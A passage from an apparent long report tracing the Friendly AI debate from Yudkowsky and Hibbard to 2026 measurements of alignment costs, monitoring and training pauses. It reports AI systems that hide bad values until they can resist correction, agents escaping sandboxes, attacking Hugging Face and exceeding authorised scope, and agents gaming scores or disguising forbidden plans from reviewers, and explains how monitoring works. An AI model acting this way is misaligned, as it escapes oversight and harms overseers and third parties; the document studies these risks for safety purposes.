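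Goertzel and Pitt thought governments very unlikely to ban AGI. Nobody could define the line between useful, limited programs and early versions of a general intelligence, and a workshop of a dozen experts had failed to agree on a definitive test. Hibbard's draft avoids part of this difficulty by using the computer's speed as the criterion, but his exemptions for harmless uses would raise it again.

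### When the first failure may be the last

People usually make new technologies safe by building them, watching them fail and improving them. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, shared Goertzel's distrust of untested theory. In a passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that releasing an all-powerful AI based on a theory would be "the world's largest bet".

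Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that the world might not survive the feedback. In 2000 he had told the Extropians that "one gets it right the first time", by designing an AI that can be trusted to recover from its programmers' mistakes. Better odds are also less comforting if any failure is final. If "significantly more likely than not" means 80%, one such AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If five projects each release one, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five turn out well is 33%.

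How much people can learn from failures depends largely on the speed of the takeoff. In May 2003 Goertzel called this the most important disagreement between Hibbard and the Institute. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, which would leave time for experiments, inspections and new laws. Goertzel expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring. He and Pitt later conceded that a community of AIs would offer no protection if one member suddenly became far more powerful than the others and changed its values.

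Even a slow takeoff would not reveal every fault. An AI that cannot yet make smiling mannequins will try to please people, whether it values their happiness or only their smiles. Researchers could test it in a simulated world where it can replace people with mannequins. This would expose an AI that values only smiles if it believed the simulation, but one that recognised the test could leave the people alone until it could replace them in the real world.

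## Yudkowsky's later view that Friendliness is hard, and the replies to it

By the time Yudkowsky argued with Hibbard about smiling faces, he had lost confidence in his own plans. According to his later account, in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals, saw what they would have done, and concluded that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. He gave his reasons in a 2004 essay, a book chapter he circulated in 2006, and a 2008 blog post.

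In these writings he never withdrew the estimate that Friendliness takes at most a tenth of the work. He came closest in June 2006, when he announced a draft of the chapter. Hibbard, replying to the announcement, quoted him as calling the draft "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and saying that people should redirect any links to *Creating Friendly AI*. Two years earlier he had complained that everything he had tried to write in the past three years was behind his current thinking by the time he published it, and those three years just include the 2001 book. So he had replaced the theory and changed his view of the assumptions behind the estimate, but he never gave a new figure for the hours.

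### Three problems instead of one

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) divided Friendly AI into three problems and ranked them by how hard he thought the theory was:

1. Keeping a well-specified goal constant while the AI rewrites itself. He thought this was relatively straightforward.
2. Choosing something good for the AI to do. He put this in the middle.
3. Finding a framework for goals that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity. He called this "the hard part".

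One of his examples of the hard part was an AI whose goal depends on a reward button that users press when it pleases them. The programmers want it to please people, but the AI may instead fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward. It would do this without changing its goal, so a solution to the first problem would only make the disaster more likely.

Building an AI that destroys humanity seemed much easier to Yudkowsky than building a Friendly one. A project could try things until some of them worked, then combine those without understanding why they worked. It could use directed evolution, or make up for its ignorance with faster computers. It could even have an exact theory of self-improvement and still choose a goal that did not do what the programmers thought it did.

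In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the work specific to Friendliness to be mostly a bounded piece of architecture. He gave no such bound in the 2004 essay. He wrote that the technical side was hard and required "actual math", but the essay covers only what he wanted the AI to aim at.

### What people would want

Yudkowsky's working model in 2001 was an AI that avoids causing involuntary harm and tries to fulfil people's requests. By 2004 he thought that fulfilling a request might not help the person who made it. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would not give him what he wanted.

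Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. He proposed that the first Friendly AI should work out the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind. Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

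He defined three quantities that affect how far the AI should trust its answer:

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It should also take less agreement to stop something than to start it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this was probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes now, but perhaps not a reason to make them fill their lives with it.

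This proposal would spare the programmers from settling moral questions, because the AI would put those questions to an idealised humanity. They would not have to get the method exactly right either, because the AI could ask what method people would prefer and replace the original. Since 2000, Yudkowsky had wanted an AI that could recover from its programmers' mistakes, and this was a more ambitious version of that idea.

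But it would add other work, because somebody would have to define "knew more" and "thought faster" precisely enough for a program to use. Yudkowsky called his own three quantities ad hoc. He thought writing an ordinary program to extrapolate volition would be completely hopeless, so programmers would have to teach a generally intelligent AI to do it. They might write and adjust the first version "over years". If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would have to stop safely instead of guessing.

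He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers might try again with a different starting point, but he thought they should get at most about three attempts. Choosing one of three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. With sixteen attempts they would have 4 bits, and he thought a team that needed so many had failed to understand the problem.

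Members of the SL4 mailing list enjoyed arguing about what such an AI would decide, but Yudkowsky thought this distracted from the technical work. He announced that anyone who wanted to speculate about it on the list would have to donate $10 to the Singularity Institute for 48 hours, or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

### Philosophical failure

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished two ways of failing. In a philosophical failure, the programmers give the AI the goal they intended, but the goal is bad.

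His example was communism. Its early supporters believed it would make people happier and richer and let them work fewer hours. That prediction turned out to be wrong. If a programmer of the time had treated communism as an end rather than a means and made it the AI's goal, the AI might have discovered that it made people poorer and established it anyway.

An AI can correct its programmers' factual mistakes if they build it to learn. Yudkowsky imagined programmers who lived before Copernicus and thought the Sun went round the Earth. Their AI could find out the truth as long as they understood how to reason from evidence, even if they knew little astronomy. But if they had made it a goal that the Sun should go round the Earth, learning astronomy would not change that goal.

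In the 2004 essay Yudkowsky had made a related argument against short lists of moral principles. Suppose that human values are the sum of many separate components:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here x is a possible future and each term measures one thing people care about, though he admitted that people don't have a formula like this in their heads. A programmer who gives the AI ten principles has covered, at best, ten of the 245 terms. An AI that maximises only those ten will give up any amount of the other 235 for a tiny gain in the ten. For example, it might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty.

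This makes the 90/10 policy that he offered companies in 2001 look much more dangerous. Supplying only part of the moral content is reasonable if the AI makes only occasional mistakes in the cases left out, but not if a powerful AI sacrifices whatever the content omits, unless the AI can learn the rest in time.

### Technical failure

A technical failure occurs when a program does what the programmers wrote but not what they thought they had written. The chapter's main example was Hibbard's proposal to reward an AI for human happiness. An AI trained on smiling people might count pictures of smiles as happiness.

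Yudkowsky was especially worried that such an AI would seem to work while it was weak and would turn to other ways of producing smiles only once it could resist correction. The programmers would therefore see no bad behaviour until it was too late to correct it.

Yudkowsky thought programmers could perhaps write an AI that cares whether they have written the wrong code for what they meant, but said that this would take effort too. If they define success as their own satisfaction with the code, the AI might rewrite their brains to make them satisfied. He kept to this view in a later book chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. Colin Allen noted in a published reply that Yudkowsky ends the chapter by calling software that does what its makers mean "a major, nontrivial technical challenge of Friendly AI".

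Technical failure undermines the 2001 estimate more than philosophical failure does. In 2001, Yudkowsky counted learning what is right as part of building the AI. But if an excellent learner can learn the wrong thing, the programmers still have to work out how to make it learn the right one. That work counts toward Friendliness rather than the rest of the AI, and nobody knew how much of it there was.

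Yudkowsky's view that Friendliness is hard also explains why he worried less than Hibbard did about who owned the first AI. People sometimes asked him what would happen if terrorists built one. He answered in 2004 that they would probably fail technically, and that the result would be as fatal as a failure by well-intentioned university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital. He thought the researchers were far more likely to build one first.

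### Why nobody could add Friendliness at the end

In 2001 Yudkowsky advised companies to add each of his structural features one step before they needed it. In the 2006 chapter, he wrote that Friendly AI "is not a module" that someone could invent when it was first needed and attach to a finished design.

Yudkowsky argued that Friendliness was hard because the most powerful AI methods of the time were unsuitable. A neural network learns by adjusting a large number of connections, and its users can't tell how it makes its decisions. Evolutionary programming produces programs that score well but may also do things nobody asked for. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that preserved its goal precisely each time it rewrote itself, and neither method could provide that. In his "nightmare scenario", researchers perfect methods that produce an unFriendly AI and must redo thirty years of work to make a Friendly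 one.

If he was right, the one-tenth figure could be correct and still mislead people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the easiest AI takes 100 programmer-years, while a design suitable for Friendliness takes 150 and Friendliness itself takes another 15. Friendliness is then a tenth of the rest of the work on that AI, but the careful project needs 165 programmer-years and the careless one needs 100. In the earlier race between two projects of equal size, the careful one would take 16.5 years, compared with 10 for the careless one, and would win only about 1% of the time.

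The 2001 estimate compared the work of making an AI Friendly with the work of building the AI itself. But the race between careful and careless projects depends on how much work a whole Friendly AI takes compared with the easiest AI a rival could build. The two comparisons give the same answer only if both kinds of project would build nearly the same AI and differ mainly in what they add to it.

Waiting until AI was close would not work either, because Yudkowsky thought the warning might come too late. He compared self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. What mattered was how many further fissions each fission caused on average. He gave 0.9994 and 1.0006 as examples of two such numbers for an AI's improvements to itself. In the first case, one improvement leads to a finite total:

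1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667 improvements

In the second case, the total number of improvements has no limit, and the number in each round doubles about every 1,155 rounds. A very small change in an AI's design could move it from one case to the other. But the comparison with the reactor also gives his critics some support. Enrico Fermi calculated beforehand that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. Nobody had a theory that would allow such a calculation for AI, so the analogy shows that a sudden jump is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

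### Training the people

The chapter also describes the time needed to learn the relevant material, in addition to the hours spent programming. Yudkowsky thought that the necessary knowledge already existed but was scattered across decision theory, probability theory, evolutionary psychology and several other fields, which no university course combined. He cited a "ten-year rule" that nobody achieves outstanding work in any field without at least ten years of effort. Mozart, for example, began composing symphonies at four but needed another thirteen years to write outstanding ones.

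If ten researchers each need ten years of training, they spend 100 working years before they write any code, as much as the whole AI takes in the earlier examples. Even if the programming were as short as Yudkowsky had predicted, a team that began to worry about Friendliness late would have no chance of catching up.

Yudkowsky did not think more money would necessarily help. If the Gates Foundation offered $100 million for research on Friendly AI, he expected a thousand scientists to rewrite their grant proposals to sound relevant and then produce many false solutions. He preferred grants that would let a few young scientists study the problem full-time for several years. In 2001 he had distinguished programmer effort from depth of understanding, and by 2006 he thought gaining that understanding was the main obstacle.

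### From better odds to proof

Yudkowsky (2008) described this change of mind in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that even after he noticed the problem of Friendly AI, he did not really believe that he could fail, much as a teenager may not really believe in car accidents. He had made careful arguments for going ahead quickly. Then he understood that, in his words, "Nature was still allowed to kill me" even if his arguments were good and his project was the best available.

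In 2001 Yudkowsky was willing to release an AI once waiting looked riskier than going ahead. By 2008 he compared this to walking across a minefield because one has good arguments for being in a hurry. He wrote that the rule that would have saved him was not to proceed "until I know positively that the ground is safe."

Taken literally, this rule can make things worse. If a careless project will release an AI with a 90% risk of disaster next month, a careful project that holds back an AI with a 10% risk has not protected anyone. Yudkowsky answered that people who don't understand the problem can't calculate how much their ignorance adds to the risk. They may think their AI has a 10% chance of failure when it has almost no chance of success. This is a fair objection to the 10% estimate, but it applies to the 90% estimate too, and a project that can't estimate either risk still has to decide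 whether to release its AI.

Samantha Atkins, who had also questioned Yudkowsky about the 2004 essay, asked in the comments whether he thought a human could ever be completely certain that a design was safe. He said he was not asking for certainty. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness meant and a mathematical proof, probably done with a computer's help, that the AI had this property when it started. The proof would assume that the transistors worked properly. He also wanted a formal theory of how the AI would decide on changes to itself, so that he could describe what would happen when it made them.

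Such a proof would address some technical failures but not philosophical ones. It could show that the AI will pursue the goal in the definition, but not whether the definition is any good. It would also be a large task, and the 2001 estimate included no time for it.

Yudkowsky recognised that this would be bad for his reputation. AI researchers respect people who have code, or who say they will write it as soon as they have money. He now had to say "I'm not ready to write code", although the Institute had started out aiming to build an AI.

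### Shane Legg's objection

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, disagreed in the comments. As he understood it, Yudkowsky planned to solve Friendliness first and then build a powerful AI. Legg thought this was risky because someone working on Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who started with Friendliness would be unlikely to win the race to build one.

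Yudkowsky replied that AI and Friendly AI were not separate stages, because problems of Friendly AI were problems of AI with many possible solutions ruled out as unstable. "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI," he wrote. This partly answers the first objection, since he would be working on a design all along, but it strengthens the second. Legg pointed out that Yudkowsky's small group was one of many around the world and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods available.

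In 2001 Yudkowsky could have answered that making an AI Friendly took an insignificant amount of extra work. He could no longer say this once he thought Friendliness was hard, so Legg thought the Institute was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. Legg proposed instead to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", whoever built it. He thought this was better even if the machine would still probably kill everyone, as long as that was no longer almost certain.

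Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that safety was such a small target that a project aimed even slightly off would miss it completely, so small improvements to an unsafe design would not make it safer. He did not object to someone stopping a project and developing a Friendly AI from its design, but he thought it was useless to perform a "Friendliness ritual" on an AI and hope for the best.

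The disagreement is largely about how much partial work achieves. Suppose the Institute has a 5% chance of finishing first, and that its AI would then have a 95% chance of turning out well. Anyone else's AI has a 1% chance. If the Institute concentrates on its own theory, the chance of a good outcome is

(5% × 95%) + (95% × 1%) = 5.7%

If the group gives up its own AI to help the others, and this raises their chance from 1% to 20%, Legg's strategy is more than three times as good as Yudkowsky's. If it raises their chance only to 2%, Yudkowsky's is nearly three times as good. In 2008 neither man had evidence to settle the question, because nobody had a powerful AI on which to test partial methods.

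Another commenter suggested a compromise in which the Institute would continue its research until the last moment it could still beat its competitors, then go ahead with whatever it had. This is close to Yudkowsky's position in 2001, and it requires the Institute to know how far along its competitors are.

### Dividing the work

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a later critique of the Singularity Institute ("SI"), accepts Legg's forecast but draws a milder conclusion. A project that doesn't try to ensure Friendliness is likely to beat one that aims for a provably Friendly design, so somebody should prepare for that. But the Institute was the only organisation really working on a formal theory, and that might be a good reason for it to continue even if it was very unlikely to succeed.

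The critique suggests that people building their own AIs may be better placed to develop safety mechanisms for them, and that the Institute could persuade these people to take safety seriously and offer them useful theoretical insights. In 2001 the Institute had hoped to do much the same through its guidelines, which were meant as a small addition to any project. The critique instead assumes that the complete solution is too demanding for most projects, which will have to make do with something less.

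This arrangement works only if the theory produces something useful before it is complete. A proof about an AI with explicit goals may not help a company whose AI is a neural network without them. But a theorist who doesn't know how to prevent a type of failure may still notice it, and a company can then test for it. The smiling-faces argument is an example, since anyone who trains an AI can check whether it has learned something other than what they intended.

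### From building an AI to preventing one

The Institute's aims changed along with Yudkowsky's opinion of the problem. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and no longer as building the intelligence themselves.

In January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. That October it discussed its strategy with Karnofsky, who had earlier criticised its reliance on untested theory. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant explained why he had moved from strategy research to technical research at the beginning of that year. He thought MIRI had to start making technical progress because nobody else would. He also thought working on Friendly AI was the only way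 to answer some questions about strategy.

One of those questions was how many designs close to a Friendly AI would be worse than a "paperclipper", the standard example of an AI whose goal has nothing to do with people. A paperclipper would kill everyone in the process of turning everything into paperclips, but an AI with almost the right goals might keep people alive in conditions they would hate. If many designs are like this, a nearly successful project could be worse than a careless one, which would be a serious problem for Legg's strategy and the 90/10 policy.

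Yudkowsky had considered political strategies in 2006, when he sorted ways of reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A single group can carry out a local strategy, a majoritarian one needs most people, and a unanimous one needs everybody. He classed building the first Friendly AI as a local strategy, but an extremely difficult one. Halting AI altogether, in his view, tended to require unanimous cooperation, which was impossible. He thought a law might require researchers to publish their plans for Friendliness if no single careless project could cause a global catastrophe. He would not argue for restrictions on supercomputers, but he would not make much effort to oppose such restrictions either, because he did not expect a Friendly AI project to need a supercomputer.

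Technical research did not solve the problem in the following decade. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the problem in time. It now wanted governments to agree on an international halt to work on AI more intelligent than people.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone will die. Companies train neural networks and do not design the goals that result, so the book largely applies the 2006 chapter's idea of technical failure to the methods that Yudkowsky had warned against.

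Yudkowsky had therefore come to support something close to Bill Joy's relinquishment, which he had opposed in 2001, because he now thought Friendliness was harder to achieve. In his example against Joy, trying to give up AI carried a total risk of about 86%, compared with 20% for building a Friendly AI. If the risk of building a Friendly AI is 95% instead, the same calculation favours trying to give up AI, even though the attempt will almost certainly fail.

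## What making AI systems safe costs today

The neural networks that Yudkowsky warned against in 2006 became the basis of the most capable AI systems. The companies that build these systems call the work of getting an AI to pursue what its makers or users intend "alignment". This is a more modest aim than Friendliness, because an AI can do exactly what one user intends and harm somebody else. Outsiders can't easily count the hours programmers spend on alignment, so they can't directly test the 2001 estimate. But they can see some of the computing power, staff and money that alignment takes, and some of the performance loss and delay it causes.

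### Computing power

An early and well-documented case is InstructGPT, a set of language models from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, whose initial training, called pretraining, taught it to predict the next word of text from the internet. A model with only this training continues whatever text it receives, which is often not what the user wanted.

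The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that people had written. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained another model to predict those rankings. They used the predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. This is similar to what Hibbard proposed in 2001, except that he would have rewarded human happiness rather than contractors' approval.

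They measured the computing work in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a day's work for a computer that performs 10^15 operations per second. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 of these, imitation took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60:

(4.9 + 60) ÷ 3,640 ≈ 1.8%

The contractors' labour and the experimental runs added to this, but Ouyang and colleagues put the total at a fraction of the cost of GPT-3.

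A later paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), gives a much lower estimate of about 0.2%. This seems to come from comparing amounts of text. The reinforcement learning used 256,000 episodes of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) each, or about 524 million tokens, which is 0.17% of the 300 billion in GPT-3's pretraining. That probably leaves out much of the work, since the researchers also had to score the answers and mixed in more pretraining text. Two reasonable-looking methods therefore differ by a factor of about nine, even for a model whose makers published their figures.

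Both figures are far below a tenth, but the training mostly taught the models to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues thought the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually did so even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

By 2026 OpenAI was also paying to monitor its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model has done and any available reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

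OpenAI estimated that this takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the computing that models use to produce their output. The share of the company's total computing depends on how much of it is monitored:

monitoring's share of the total = 20% × monitored inference ÷ all computing

Monitoring adds 5% to the total if monitored inference makes up a quarter of it, and more than 10% only if monitored inference makes up more than half. In August, OpenAI required monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. It also required monitoring of all tool use by its newer model, Astra.

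This can't simply be added to the 1.8%, because a company fine-tunes a model once but has to monitor it for as long as it runs. Monitoring also doesn't change the model's goals. The cost of training those goals has become harder to separate, because OpenAI now applies its alignment techniques across more stages of reinforcement learning. A reward that stops a model from cheating on a programming task makes it both better behaved and more useful, so working out the cost of safety now requires an answer to Hibbard's question about where intelligence ends and Friendliness begins.

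### Performance

Aligning a model may also make it worse at some tasks, which Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". After alignment training, GPT-3 did worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, but the model still did worse than the original GPT-3 on translation and two of the reading tests.

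The tax was negative for the people using the model. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. A company with no interest in safety would have had good reason to do this training. This supports Yudkowsky's view that careful projects need not fall far behind, but only where safety coincides with what customers want. Customers want a model that follows instructions, and they may be less willing to pay for one that refuses them.

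Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more recent measurement in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents to search for training methods to correct ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. They rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores on three tests of college-level knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. For all ten faults, the agents found a method that reduced the fault without clearly lowering those scores.

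This is good evidence that the tax can be small, but a method could pass despite some loss. It failed only if the retrained model's 95% confidence interval on one of the tests lay entirely below the original model's. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the original model gets 70% right, which gives an interval of about 67% to 73%. A retrained model that gets 65% right has an interval of about 62% to 68%. The intervals overlap, so the method passes despite a loss of five points. Chen and colleagues also warned that their methods might harm abilities they hadn't measured.

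It isn't always easy to make a system safer while preserving its abilities, either. Human experts contributed ideas for seven of the ten faults, but for three of those seven, none of their ideas both passed the ability tests and scored above zero on safety.

### Delay

The delays of 2026 were easier to see. In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model and would slow its development until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped again.

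| Company and time | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Different for each piece of work |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
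| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. This overstates OpenAI's lost time, since other work continued. But it may also leave out some delays, because in August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

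OpenAI used the September pause to find and repair security flaws. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

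OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It did so after internal tests in which, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

Anthropic, OpenAI's rival and the maker of the Claude models, announced its six-week delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of its alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so he would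 hardly agree with Yudkowsky that the time a careful project loses is insignificant.

The delay sets Anthropic back further because development has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, six weeks of lost work means as much lost progress as twelve weeks would have the year before. But Anthropic did not lose all six weeks of progress, since smaller-scale research continued.

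Not everyone believes that Anthropic made a real sacrifice by delaying training. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. A stock index was adding the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy shares, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

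The work behind these delays differs from the work Yudkowsky had in mind. Much of OpenAI's time went into isolating its models from the internet, and part of Anthropic's into preventing theft. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that people could trust without confining it, and he assumed that no confinement would hold a superintelligence anyway. OpenAI says it relies heavily on security during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment. To that extent, it lost those weeks because it didn't have a Friendly AI, and better alignment might have saved some of them.

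### Staff and money

Anthropic used its delay to move staff to safety work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to working on safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving. These figures come from the company itself and count only transfers, so they don't show what share of its staff works on alignment.

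Transfers can change that ratio quickly, because each person who moves is added to one side and subtracted from the other. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 work on safety. The ratio of safety researchers to others is 100 to 900, or about 11%, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure. If 150 of the others move to safety, the ratio becomes 250 to 750, or about 33%.

The answer also depends on who counts as safety staff. UA.News reported that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The engineers who did this made models harder to steal or misuse, but not necessarily better behaved. A broad count of safety staff would include them, even though most of them were not working on Yudkowsky's problem.

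Money seems less scarce than people. In 2000 Yudkowsky guessed that $100 million to $1 billion would take the Singularity Institute to the Singularity. Anthropic raised about $81 billion from its November 2026 listing alone. But *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on Anthropic's research blog, describes alignment as "bottlenecked by human researchers", who have far more promising ideas than time to pursue them. If this is right, a low share of staff working on safety partly reflects a shortage of suitable people. Yudkowsky predicted much the same in 2006, when he doubted that a large grant would buy real progress.

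### Using AI to do the research

Several groups at Anthropic have tried to get around this shortage by giving the work to AI. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presents an agent that corrects safety faults in language models with very little human help. Wen and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and reported that the agents did better than human researchers.

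The August study by Chen and colleagues is the broadest test. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read one another's findings before trying again.

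The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers used three to five tests for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't get a good score by focusing on one easy test.

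The researchers also guarded against shortcuts by hiding the test questions from the agents and preventing them from copying answers from a more capable model. They hid one further test for each fault from the agents completely, and the leading method improved on the original model in that test for all ten faults. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they helped with almost every fault in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

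For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing a method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults the humans addressed. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the humans. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore did not treat this as a direct comparison.

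The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost

5 × 48 × $4 = $960

plus about 75 hours of chip time for 150 attempts. One person's eight hours cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the work of choosing and checking the tests, which people did.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers used one Claude model, Sonnet 5, to train an early version of a slightly more capable one, Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had around 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Open models have needed far more data. Tülu 3's training, for example, used about 300,000 comparisons between answers, 125 times as many examples.

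This looks a lot like the "90/10" policy that Yudkowsky offered companies in 2001, but the agent did not do nine-tenths of the work, because the early version had already received some training with alignment in mind. The score also covers only the same ten faults.

A monitoring program flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the reviewer and the monitor also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues warned that an agent more strongly driven by reward might tamper with the scoring or hide its cheating better.

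### Whether the AI can do its own share

Yudkowsky's estimate was low partly because he expected the AI to do much of the work by learning what was right and repairing its programmers' mistakes. The new experiments revive part of this idea, since AI agents find training methods that programmers would otherwise have to find. But these agents improve another model's results on tests that people have chosen, while Yudkowsky's AI was supposed to notice when its programmers had chosen the wrong test.

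Even successful automation may not make alignment a smaller share of the total work. In the earlier example, an AI needs 100 programmer-years for its intelligence and 10 for its Friendliness. If AI agents cut both by 90%, people spend 10 programmer-years on intelligence and 1 on Friendliness, so the ratio is still a tenth. If the agents speed up only the work on intelligence, people spend 10 programmer-years on each. Yudkowsky foresaw something similar when he excluded directed evolution from his estimate.

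METR's researchers believed that help from AI was already a large part of why Anthropic was developing its models faster. Chen and colleagues expected alignment to benefit less from automation as models improve. Their agents could try a new idea every half hour, because the faults were easy to provoke in short tests. More serious faults may appear only after a model has worked on something for days, so an agent may need many long runs to test a single idea. Capabilities research might continue to progress faster than alignment, because feedback is easier to get in capabilities research.

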